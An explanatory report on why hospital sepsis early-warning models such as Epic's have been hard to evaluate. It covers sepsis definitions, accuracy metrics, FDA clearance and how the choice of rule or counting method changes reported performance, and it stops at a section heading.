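# Evaluating sepsis early-warning models in hospitals: why it has been difficult and what proof of benefit would require

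## What sepsis early-warning models do and how they came into use

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. A sepsis early-warning model is software that uses hospital patients' electronic records to score each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes, and alerts staff when a score is high. Hundreds of hospitals in the United States use one. The argument for using them is that sepsis can kill within days, its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, and software can monitor every patient at once. Evidence that the alerts save lives has been hard to obtain.

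### Sepsis and its treatment

The international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths worldwide each year. For the United States, the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024) gives roughly 1.7 million adult cases and nearly 270,000 deaths. Many survivors live with new or worse physical, cognitive or mental health problems.

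The infection can start in the lungs, the urinary tract, the abdomen or a wound. Organs elsewhere in the body then begin to fail. Blood pressure drops, the kidneys produce less urine, and the patient becomes breathless or confused. Diagnosis is straightforward when the infection is obvious and is clearly causing the organ failure. Prescott and colleagues describe it as harder when the infection is unconfirmed and the organ failure could have another cause. For example, if a patient with heart failure becomes breathless and their blood pressure falls, the cause could be pneumonia with sepsis or the heart failure itself. The large volumes of fluid used to treat sepsis can make heart failure worse.

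Laboratory tests do not quickly show whether a patient has sepsis. Blood cultures are positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis, and even with every other test, clinicians identify an organism in just 60–70%. The guideline panel therefore treats sepsis as a clinical diagnosis that no single test can confirm or exclude, and it classifies suspected cases as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. Researchers who count cases afterwards need a more definite rule, and they use several competing ones.

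Sepsis treatment involves several urgent steps. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend that staff draw blood cultures and then give antibiotics, ideally within one hour of recognising probable or definite sepsis, or any suspected septic shock (sepsis with failing circulation). If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, staff can investigate for up to three hours before treating. Patients with poor circulation receive at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. If blood pressure stays low, staff add drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Surgeons drain an abscess or remove another source of infection, ideally within six hours of diagnosis.

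The antibiotic deadlines run from when someone recognises or first suspects sepsis, and an alert is meant to make that happen sooner. How much patients benefit from starting antibiotics earlier is less certain than the deadlines imply, because the panel rates the evidence for its antibiotic timings as very low certainty.

### From the record to the bedside

To build a model, developers label the records of past hospital stays as sepsis or not, then fit a statistical formula that predicts the label from the recorded data. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 with its widely used health record software, was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the inputs. Version 2, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can tune version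 2 on data from their own past patients.

Once the model is live, it scores patients automatically. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that at four US health systems both versions of Epic's model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for every patient in the emergency department or on a ward. Epic advises against relying on version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because the scores vary too much.

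The system notifies staff only when a patient's score rises above a set level, called the alert threshold. For example, a patient might be two days out from bowel surgery in a hospital with a threshold of 35. At two in the morning a nurse records a faster pulse and a slight fever, and the score climbs from 18 to 29. A blood result arrives at four, the score reaches 41, and an alert appears in the record. The nurse checks the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether this is sepsis, ordinary recovery from surgery or something else, and whether to order cultures and antibiotics. Some hospitals respond to an alert by sending a whole team to the bedside, a practice known as a "sepsis huddle".

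Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The right threshold also differs between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient scoring 25 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Because a patient above the threshold tends to stay there, hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts without making any single alert more accurate.

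Five systems recur in the research:

- The Epic Sepsis Model, versions 1 and 2, comes with Epic's record software and is the most important of the five by sheer reach.
- TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, came out of Johns Hopkins University and is the forerunner of the product that the company Bayesian Health now sells.
- COMPOSER is a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego.
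- Sepsis Watch is a machine-learning model from Duke University's health system.
- Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, combines record data with blood markers of inflammation and produces one score when a clinician orders it.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Nearly all published claims for these systems use a handful of measures, most of which are calculated from a table of four counts. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance file for Bayesian Health's monitor (FDA, 2026) provides a real example. It covers 7,732 hospital stays, and physicians who reviewed the records judged that 233 of them involved sepsis.

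| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

(A sepsis stay counts as flagged here only if a flag came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis.)

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, which was 185 of 233, or 79%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, which was 6,715 of 7,499, or just under 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that concern a true case, matters more to staff because they encounter the model through its alerts. Of 969 flagged stays, 185 involved sepsis, a PPV of 19%. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV, so staff would assess about five flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

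The result depends on what is counted. The table counts each hospital stay once, which researchers call encounter-level evaluation. But one patient can set off many flags, and only 221 of the monitor's 1,895 flags were for a patient with sepsis within the 24-hour window. Counting each flag separately lowers the PPV to 11.7%, meaning staff would assess between eight and nine flags for each correct one. Prediction-level evaluation counts every score the model produces, including those below the threshold.

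PPV also depends on how common sepsis is among the monitored patients. In the table, about 3% of stays involved sepsis. If the figure were 22%, as it might be among patients with suspected infection, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield a PPV of about 68%. A developer can therefore report a much higher PPV simply by testing the model on patients among whom sepsis is more common.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.81 means that the patient with sepsis scores higher in 81 of 100 such pairs. This makes it useful for comparing models, but a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms, because the AUROC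 does not measure how many alerts go off.

Lead time is the interval between the alert and time zero, the moment at which sepsis begins under a given definition. Some researchers instead measure it to the point when clinicians recognize sepsis, for instance when they first order antibiotics. The choice matters because an alert can come five hours before time zero but two hours after a doctor has started treatment.

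### What must be true for an alert to help

None of these measures records what happened to the patient afterwards. For an alert to do any good, five claims must all hold:

1. The model flags patients who truly have sepsis or are about to develop it.
2. It flags them before staff have recognised the sepsis themselves.
3. Staff act on the alert.
4. Their action changes the patient's treatment early enough to make a difference.
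5. The gain exceeds the harm, including harm to patients who never had sepsis.

Fewer patients can benefit at each step between the alert and the treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 80 of them. Staff already know about 40 of the 80. They act on the alert for 30 of the other 40, and for 15 of those 30 the antibiotics arrive early enough to matter. A model with 80% sensitivity has then given at most 15 of the 100 patients a chance to benefit, and most of those 15 might have survived anyway. At the 19% PPV in the table, staff have also had to assess about 420 flagged patients, about 340 of whom did not have sepsis.

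Sepsis early-warning models can cause harm in several ways. FDA (2024), the order that created a device class for sepsis software, lists unnecessary treatment for patients whom a model scores too high, delayed treatment for those it scores too low, and overreliance by staff on the result. Another harm is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many false or unhelpful alerts pay less attention to them, and can also start paying less attention to alerts about other conditions.

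Later sections cover the evidence for each of these claims. Most of the literature consists of accuracy studies, which can support only the claim that the models identify true cases of sepsis and, if timing is measured carefully, the claim that they do so before staff do.

### How the models reached the wards

Companies could sell sepsis models without first showing in trials that patients benefit, as they would have to do for a new sepsis drug. Several pressures led hospitals to adopt the models.

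One reason hospitals adopted these models was the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, which strongly recommends screening acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis. Wong and colleagues credit that recommendation with the broad adoption of automated prediction tools in US hospitals, but it gives limited support to machine learning. In the 2026 edition, Prescott and colleagues carried the recommendation over from 2021 without a new formal review of the evidence, although they cite newer trials in its favour, including a large trial of a simple rule-based alert. The tools they name for use in hospital are older scores, such as the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can calculate from vital signs. In the screening advice, they say only that artificial intelligence is attracting attention and that future research should involve comparative studies.

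The strong recommendation to screen would complicate those comparative studies. Under the panel's grading scheme, such a recommendation means that researchers' resources are better spent on other topics. A hospital that accepts the advice is also unlikely to agree to a trial in which one arm has no screening. The natural trial would therefore compare a machine-learning model with an inexpensive vital-signs score, and the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no screening.

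Payment and reporting rules also encouraged hospitals to adopt these models. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, has hospitals report on SEP-1, a measure of whether they delivered a set of sepsis treatments on time. Guideline Central (2026) describes SEP-1 as a central part of the national effort to improve early recognition and treatment. It also notes that the agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are preparing measures that focus on outcomes. Until those measures take effect, hospitals have a direct reason to buy any tool that promises faster treatment, whether or not it reduces deaths.

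Convenience probably mattered as well, because a hospital that already used Epic's record software could turn on Epic's model without bringing in another supplier. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. They were still using version 1 even though several outside teams had by then found it poor at separating patients with sepsis from the rest. Wong and colleagues published the first multicentre validation of version 2 by outside researchers in February 2026, about four years after Epic released it. They measured accuracy and state that their study was not designed to assess the effect on deaths.

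Hospitals could have filled some of the gap by checking the models on their own patients, but many apparently have not. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, write that health systems commonly put such tools into use without internal validation. The 60% threshold differed so much between Michigan and Atlanta that a hospital that copies its settings from elsewhere cannot know how many cases it will miss. Even a diligent local check usually measures only accuracy, so it would show whether the alerts identify the right patients but not whether those patients do better.

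### What US regulators require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software for clinicians from that category. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

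Sepsis alerts have difficulty meeting the independent-review criterion. In FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its output. Urgency also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the agency had already clarified in 2022 that software giving a risk score or probability for a condition should count as a device.

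FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026, and its commissioner said the change cut unnecessary regulation. Little changed for sepsis alerts. The revision dropped a 2022 line that had excluded software supporting time-critical decisions from the exemption, and some readers concluded that urgent software was now exempt. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, argues that they misread it, since FDA still gives software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as an example of a device. The training organisation CITI Program reads the guidance the same way and names sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that remain devices. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, finds no fundamental deregulatory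 shift in the document as a whole.

The guidance is not legally binding, and in practice hospitals were using sepsis tools without FDA review well before the agency authorised any. As of June 2026, the FDA's class for sepsis software held two products, Sepsis ImmunoScore and Bayesian Health's monitor, according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The class does not include the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals use.

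FDA authorised ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. It is hardly an early-warning system in the sense described above, because it is for patients in whom a clinician already suspects sepsis and for whom a blood culture has been ordered. According to FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, it is not for continuous monitoring or alerts.

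The evidence came from stored data and frozen blood samples at three hospitals. Physicians who could not see the scores judged which of 698 patients had sepsis within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.81, against a preset goal of 0.75, and the share of patients with sepsis rose from 3% in the lowest of four risk categories to 70% in the highest. In 99 of the 151 patients with sepsis, the condition had begun before the score was ready. The developers, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, explain in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that they decided, in consultation with FDA, to count these patients along with those who developed sepsis later because treatment is similar either way. That reason is fair for a diagnostic test but would be weak for a product that promises early warning.

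In the ImmunoScore file, none of the patients in the lowest category died in hospital, compared with 18% of those in the highest. The score therefore tracks how ill patients are, but these data cannot show whether using it changes their outcomes, because no clinician had the score when treating them. Prescott and colleagues reviewed ImmunoScore alongside several new blood tests for sepsis, found no study of patient outcomes for any of them, and made no recommendation.

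The 2024 order also set requirements for later products. Makers must test accuracy on representative patients against a justified reference diagnosis, check that staff can use the device safely, and monitor its performance after sale. The order does not require a trial of patient outcomes.

Bayesian Health's monitor is much closer to what hospitals run. It draws on 115 items from the record, covers every adult patient whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and displays "Sepsis Risk High" when its threshold is crossed. The FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026, and the company announced the decision on 12 May. Clearance came through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison product was ImmunoScore, a one-off test for patients already suspected of having sepsis.

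For the supporting study (see the table of counts above), the company had committed to showing that sensitivity and specificity were both above 80%, even at the lower end of the margin of error. Specificity met this target, but sensitivity was 79.4%, with a margin from 74.2% to 84.6%. FDA still cleared the device based on "the totality of device performance", including the 11.7% of flags that were correct. Flags raised after sepsis had begun could also count as correct, so the result does not establish that the device gave early warning.

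Bayesian Health reports better results in its announcement, published by Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*: 82% sensitivity, physician confirmation of one case in three, and an 18% lower chance of death when clinicians act on alerts in time. These figures come from a non-randomised study that the company dates to 2022 and that FDA's summary of the evidence for clearance does not mention.

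## What counts as a case of sepsis

The 79% sensitivity of Bayesian Health's monitor was calculated from 233 hospital stays that physicians judged to involve sepsis. Other physicians, or a computer applying a fixed rule, would probably have counted a different number of cases, and the sensitivity would have changed even though the monitor had not. The same is true of every accuracy figure for a sepsis model. Because no test can confirm sepsis, evaluators have to apply some rule to the records, and the rule they choose determines which patients count as cases and when time zero falls.

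The competing rules start from much the same idea. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, distinguish the definition of sepsis, which describes the illness, from clinical criteria, which staff can measure in a patient. They define sepsis as involving a "dysregulated" response to infection, but accept that no current clinical measure captures that dysregulation. In practice, evaluators look for signs of infection together with signs of failing organs, and the rules differ over which signs count.

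### Four rules and their clocks

Sepsis-3 is the usual standard in research, and version 2 of Epic's model learns to predict it. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems from 0, for normal, to 4. Evaluators can assume a starting score of zero for patients with no known organ dysfunction. The two lowest grades above normal matter most for borderline cases:

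| Organ system | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs (oxygen pressure in arterial blood, in mmHg, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air breathed) | Below 400 | Below 300 |
| Clotting (platelets per microlitre) | Below 150,000 | Below 100,000 |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg | Low-dose dopamine or any dobutamine, drugs that support the circulation |
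| Brain (Glasgow Coma Scale; 15 is fully alert) | 13–14 | 10–12 |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 |

Hospital records rarely state when someone first suspected an infection, so Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, inferred it from the timing of antibiotics and cultures of blood or other body fluids. The culture had to follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first, and the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours if the culture came first. They treated the earlier of the two events as the onset of infection. They then looked for organ dysfunction from 48 hours before onset to 24 hours after it, so a patient's organs can start to fail almost two days before the recorded onset.

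The argument for Sepsis-3 is that it identifies patients at risk of dying. Among intensive care patients with suspected infection, Seymour and colleagues found that SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the older criteria based on signs of inflammation. Outside intensive care, the two were much closer, at 0.79 and 0.76. These results measure how well the criteria predict death, which is not quite the same as how well they identify sepsis.

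SEP-1, the federal quality measure, still uses the older signs. According to American Data Network's *Severe Sepsis Tipsheet* (2017), a patient must meet three criteria within six hours of one another:

- Someone has documented a suspected infection. "Possible infection" is enough. The Ohio Hospital Association (2024) tells reviewers to accept nurses' notes but to exclude viral and fungal infections.
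- The patient has at least two signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36.0°C, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, or a white cell count above 12,000, below 4,000 or with more than 10% immature cells.
- At least one organ is failing. A systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg qualifies, as does a mean arterial pressure below 65, a systolic fall of more than 40, or one of several signs from other organs.

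Time zero is when the patient meets the last of the three criteria. SEP-1 measures whether treatment was on time, so an auditor must be able to determine time zero from the chart. The *Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures* gives staff three hours from time zero to measure lactate (a blood chemical that often rises when the circulation is failing), draw cultures and start antibiotics.

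The main reason to judge a model by SEP-1 is that US hospitals are already accountable for their performance on it. SEP-1's weakness is its reliance on the SIRS signs, which Singer and colleagues' task force unanimously considered unhelpful for identifying sepsis. Many inpatients have two or more of these signs without any infection. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive care patients with infection and new organ failure had fewer than two.

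The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to count sepsis in the same way across hospitals and years. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, set out its criteria. The patient must have a blood culture, whatever its result, and at least four days of new antibiotics, including an intravenous one, starting within two days of the culture. Fewer days are enough if the patient dies or leaves for a hospice or another acute hospital first. At least one of these must also occur within two days of the culture:

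- Staff start vasopressors, the drugs that tighten the blood vessels.
- Staff start mechanical ventilation.
- Creatinine doubles, or the kidneys' filtration rate falls by half.
- Bilirubin doubles and reaches 2.0 mg/dL.
- Platelets fall by half to below 100,000.
- Lactate reaches 2.0 mmol/L (an optional criterion).

In its reporting instructions, CDC (2017) dates the event to the day of the culture or the first antibiotic, whichever is earlier. A calendar day is precise enough for national statistics but not for judging whether an alert came three hours early, so researchers who use ASE for that purpose have to define a more precise onset time themselves. Rhee and colleagues also point out that the method can't guide care at the bedside because it works only in retrospect.

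Billing codes take even less work to collect, since hospitals already assign them after discharge to get paid. Researchers can search for "explicit" codes that name sepsis, or use the "implicit" Angus method, which pairs any infection code with any organ failure code from the same stay. Neither kind of code gives a time zero, the point at which sepsis is considered to have begun. The UK government's *Non technical summary of the protocol for the identification of sepsis cases* notes that the datasets containing these codes have no repeated measurements of temperature or blood pressure.

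The choice of codes can change the count several-fold. In German claims data, *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* found between 231 and 1,006 cases a year per 100,000 adults, depending on the codes used. Coding habits also change over time. Rhee and colleagues found that explicitly coded sepsis rose by about 10% a year in US hospitals from 2009 to 2014, while sepsis identified by clinical criteria hardly changed. CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* lists growing awareness and higher payments for sepsis as likely reasons.

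### One patient under each rule

An invented patient shows how far the rules can diverge. A 68-year-old woman with no organ disease is recovering from hip surgery. Her hospital is running a model in silent mode, which means that it scores live patients without showing staff the output. On Tuesday:

- At 08:00 her temperature is 38.6°C and her pulse is 108.
- At 09:00 her score crosses the alert threshold.
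- At 09:30 a blood test gives an oxygen ratio of 280, worth two SOFA points, and a lactate of 1.8. A nurse writes "possible pneumonia".
- At 10:00 a doctor orders blood cultures, and the nurse draws them at once.
- At 11:00 she receives an intravenous antibiotic.
- At 13:00 her blood pressure falls to 86/50. Fluids soon restore it.

Five days of antibiotics clear the infection. Her discharge summary records pneumonia and a brief episode of low blood pressure.

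| Rule | Result | Time zero | How the 09:00 alert counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Sepsis | 10:00, the culture | Correct, one hour early |
| SEP-1 criteria | Sepsis | 13:00, the low blood pressure | Correct, four hours early |
| Adult Sepsis Event | No sepsis | None | False alarm |
| Explicit billing codes | No sepsis | None | False alarm |
| Infection and organ failure codes | Sepsis, if the coder entered the low blood pressure | None | Correct, but with no measurable lead time |

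The woman's culture and antibiotics satisfy the infection half of ASE, but she never needed a ventilator or vasopressors, and her blood results stayed within its limits, though a lactate of 2.0 would have made her a case. She also would not enter the official SEP-1 figures, even though she meets the clinical criteria. The measure starts from patients with a sepsis discharge code, whose charts reviewers then read by hand, according to a data guide from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). Researchers who apply SEP-1 to every patient are therefore using a computerised approximation of it.

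### One model, three sets of results

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of rule matters in practice. They studied version 2 of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system with nine hospitals in the study. The team first trained the model on about 250,000 of the system's own encounters from 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the target. From March to August 2024 it ran silently on 198,494 further encounters and scored patients every 15 minutes. The team then applied three rules to the same patients and the same scores:

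| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

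Epic's model looks best under SEP-1 by AUROC and best under Sepsis-3 by the area under the precision-recall curve. That curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold, so the area under it is roughly an average PPV, which depends on how common sepsis is. Scoring patients at random would give an area equal to the incidence, which is 0.029 for Sepsis-3, 0.012 for SEP-1 and 0.020 for ASE. The model's areas were about 8, 13 and 6 times as large. Relative to chance, the three definitions rank in the same order as they do by AUROC, and SEP-1 is second by area in the table mainly because it has so few cases.

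The AUROC is higher for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3, which the team used to train the model, and the reason is less obvious. One likely reason is that SEP-1 patients have abnormal vital signs, which are among the model's inputs. They were also very ill, and 21.9% died in hospital, compared with 18.7% of patients who met the ASE definition.

The definitions of time zero probably contribute as well. For patients with sepsis, the team's analysis by threshold used the highest score before time zero; for everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. A patient whose ASE time zero is 1.7 hours after arrival has about seven scores by then, some of them from the first hour, when Epic advises caution. A patient without sepsis who stays five days has about 480 chances to cross the threshold.

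Patients who were easy to identify as not having sepsis also raised all three AUROCs. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis under any rule. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE.

Changing only the rule produced a gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest overall AUROC, which is large enough to make a mediocre model look better than a good one. Accuracy figures from studies that used different rules therefore can't be used to rank the models. Similar case counts don't make rules interchangeable either. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* compared three sets of criteria that gave similar yearly totals in national data and found that they mostly picked out different patients.

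### Epic, Michigan and billing codes

The best-known dispute about Epic's model was partly about definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed version 1 using stays that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan evaluation, objected that billing differs between services and hospitals. He also argued that Epic had in effect built a model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when.

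Singh's team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and CDC, excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened, and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. Singh said the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, but did not say that Epic's analysis was wrong. Because the team changed both the definition and the timing, the difference does not show how much of Epic's higher AUROC came from the billing codes.

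Michigan's choice was more useful for a hospital that wants to improve its Medicare results. Epic has since moved to Sepsis-3 for version 2. This change resolves the objection about billing but only part of the objection about recognition, because Sepsis-3 also times the onset of sepsis from when a clinician takes a culture or gives an antibiotic.

### Patients whom nobody suspected

Suppose staff had blamed the hip patient's low oxygen on a partly collapsed lung, which is common after surgery, and nobody had mentioned infection, taken a culture or given antibiotics. She would have the same pneumonia and failing organs, but she would not be a case under any of the rules. The 09:00 alert would count as a false alarm under all of them, even though it is the alert that could have helped her most.

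When researchers apply Sepsis-3 and ASE to records, they count only patients whom clinicians suspected of having an infection and treated for it. SEP-1 depends on a written mention of infection, and billing codes depend on a diagnosis. If 100 patients had sepsis and clinicians missed 10 of them, a model that flagged only those 10 would have a measured sensitivity of zero. A patient who receives cultures and antibiotics for what turns out to be heart failure can also wrongly count as a case. The data do not show how many patients clinicians missed, because staff did not order the relevant tests for them.

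Whether organ dysfunction is recorded also depends on clinicians' decisions. Seymour and colleagues and Rhee and colleagues both treated missing laboratory results as normal, so an organ that nobody tested counted as healthy. More testing can therefore raise the number of recorded sepsis cases even if sepsis itself is no more common. When Rhee and colleagues included lactate in their criteria, the incidence of sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year; without it, the rise was 0.6% and could have been chance. They attributed the difference to hospitals ordering more lactate tests. An alert that prompts such tests can add labelled cases in the same way. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* adds that ASE's reliance on vasopressors and ventilators biases it towards patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment.

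### How well the rules match physicians' judgement

Researchers usually check an automated rule by having physicians read a sample of charts. In Rhee and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed 510 stays at five hospitals, using Sepsis-3 and without knowing which stays ASE had flagged. ASE found 70% of the cases the physicians identified (margin of error 53% to 92%), and 70% of the stays it flagged were true cases. Explicit billing codes found only 32% of cases, but 75% of the stays they flagged were true cases. Adding the implicit codes raised the first figure to 66% and lowered the second to 31%.

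Given these figures, even a model that agreed perfectly with the physicians would have a sensitivity and PPV of only about 70% when judged by ASE.

Automated versions of Sepsis-3 have come closer. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection* reports 95% sensitivity and a 92% PPV in a review of 426 cases at a Stockholm hospital, but only for patients who already had sepsis when they arrived. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* describes another Swedish algorithm with 89% sensitivity overall and 79% for sepsis that began in hospital, which is the more relevant figure for ward alerts.

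Most of the 13 cases that ASE missed in Rhee and colleagues' study involved low oxygen without a ventilator, as with the hip patient, and none of the 13 patients died. A common reason for the 57 false positives was that clinicians had suspected an infection that reviewers later ruled out. When the team counted clinicians' suspicion as infection and used ASE's own thresholds for organ dysfunction, the PPV rose to 88%. Much of the disagreement between ASE and the reviewers is therefore about whether the patient had an infection, which reviewers decide using information that clinicians did not yet have.

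Physician review is still the best check available, because a reader can weigh notes, scans and alternative explanations that a fixed rule leaves out. But it still depends partly on whether the treating team suspected infection. Rhee and colleagues' reviewers could accept a "possible" infection only if the team had presumed one and treated it. Review also takes a lot of expert time. Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis in silico*, describe a project that used an 18-member committee to label 375 emergency visits, with two experts on each case and a third if needed. They also cite a concern that experts bring their own ideas of sepsis to the task.

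Judging whether patients have sepsis while they are still in hospital removes most of the hindsight. Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, report that a specialist unit at a Spanish hospital did this for five years and confirmed 11,864 cases in 218,715 episodes. The specialists assessed patients within hours, but only those flagged through one of six routes, such as a doctor's suspicion, a positive culture or an automated alert. Time zero was when the unit confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended partly on how quickly the specialists reached the patient. They used a modified version of the older SIRS-based criteria, partly because Sepsis-3 had proved less sensitive among their patients. Comparing sensitivity in this way already requires assuming some other standard for who had sepsis.

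## What the published accuracy figures measure

After defining sepsis, evaluators must decide whether to measure accuracy per hospital stay or per score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for version 2 of Epic's model, using the same patients, scores and definition of sepsis. Their data covered 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital network around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, which they call excellent, when they counted each stay once, and 0.62, not far above chance, when they counted each score separately.

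### Counting stays and counting scores

In an encounter-level evaluation, researchers reduce each stay to a single result. For a patient with sepsis, they take the highest score before time zero, sometimes counting only the last few hours. For everyone else, they take the highest score of the whole stay. They count the stay as flagged if that score reaches the alert threshold. The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes encounter-level measurement, with a fixed window before onset, as typical for sepsis models.

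In a prediction-level evaluation, researchers treat every score as a separate forecast over a chosen time horizon, such as four hours. A score above the threshold counts as correct if sepsis begins within four hours and as a false alarm otherwise, even if sepsis begins in the fifth hour. A score below the threshold counts as a miss if sepsis begins within four hours.

In an invented example, a model scores two patients every 15 minutes. One is a woman who develops sepsis ten hours after she arrives. Her score is above the threshold for an hour from hour 4 (four scores) and again for the two hours before sepsis onset, or time zero (eight scores). The other is a man who stays five days without developing sepsis. His score is above the threshold for three hours after an operation (12 scores).

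| Method | Correct | False | Missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter-level | 1 stay | 1 stay | 0 stays | 100% | 50% |
| Prediction-level, 4-hour horizon | 8 scores | 16 scores | 8 scores | 50% | 33% |
| Prediction-level, 8-hour horizon | 12 scores | 12 scores | 20 scores | 38% | 50% |

With the four-hour horizon, the woman's early high scores count as false alarms, even though she later developed sepsis. Lengthening the horizon to eight hours makes them count as correct, which raises the PPV. It also lowers sensitivity, because her score should now have been above the threshold from hour 2 and mostly was not.

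Neither method quite matches what staff experience. A patient who sets off ten false alerts in a week adds only one false positive to an encounter-level evaluation. The man above adds 12 to a prediction-level evaluation, though his nurse might have seen a single alert. Wong and colleagues suggest that results for the whole stay can help with decisions made once per patient, such as adding someone to a sepsis watchlist. A short horizon is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to reassess a patient now. Tuttle and colleagues, who favour wider use of prediction-level results, accept that those results depend on the researchers' choice of horizon and are harder to interpret clinically.

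### Version 1 at Michigan

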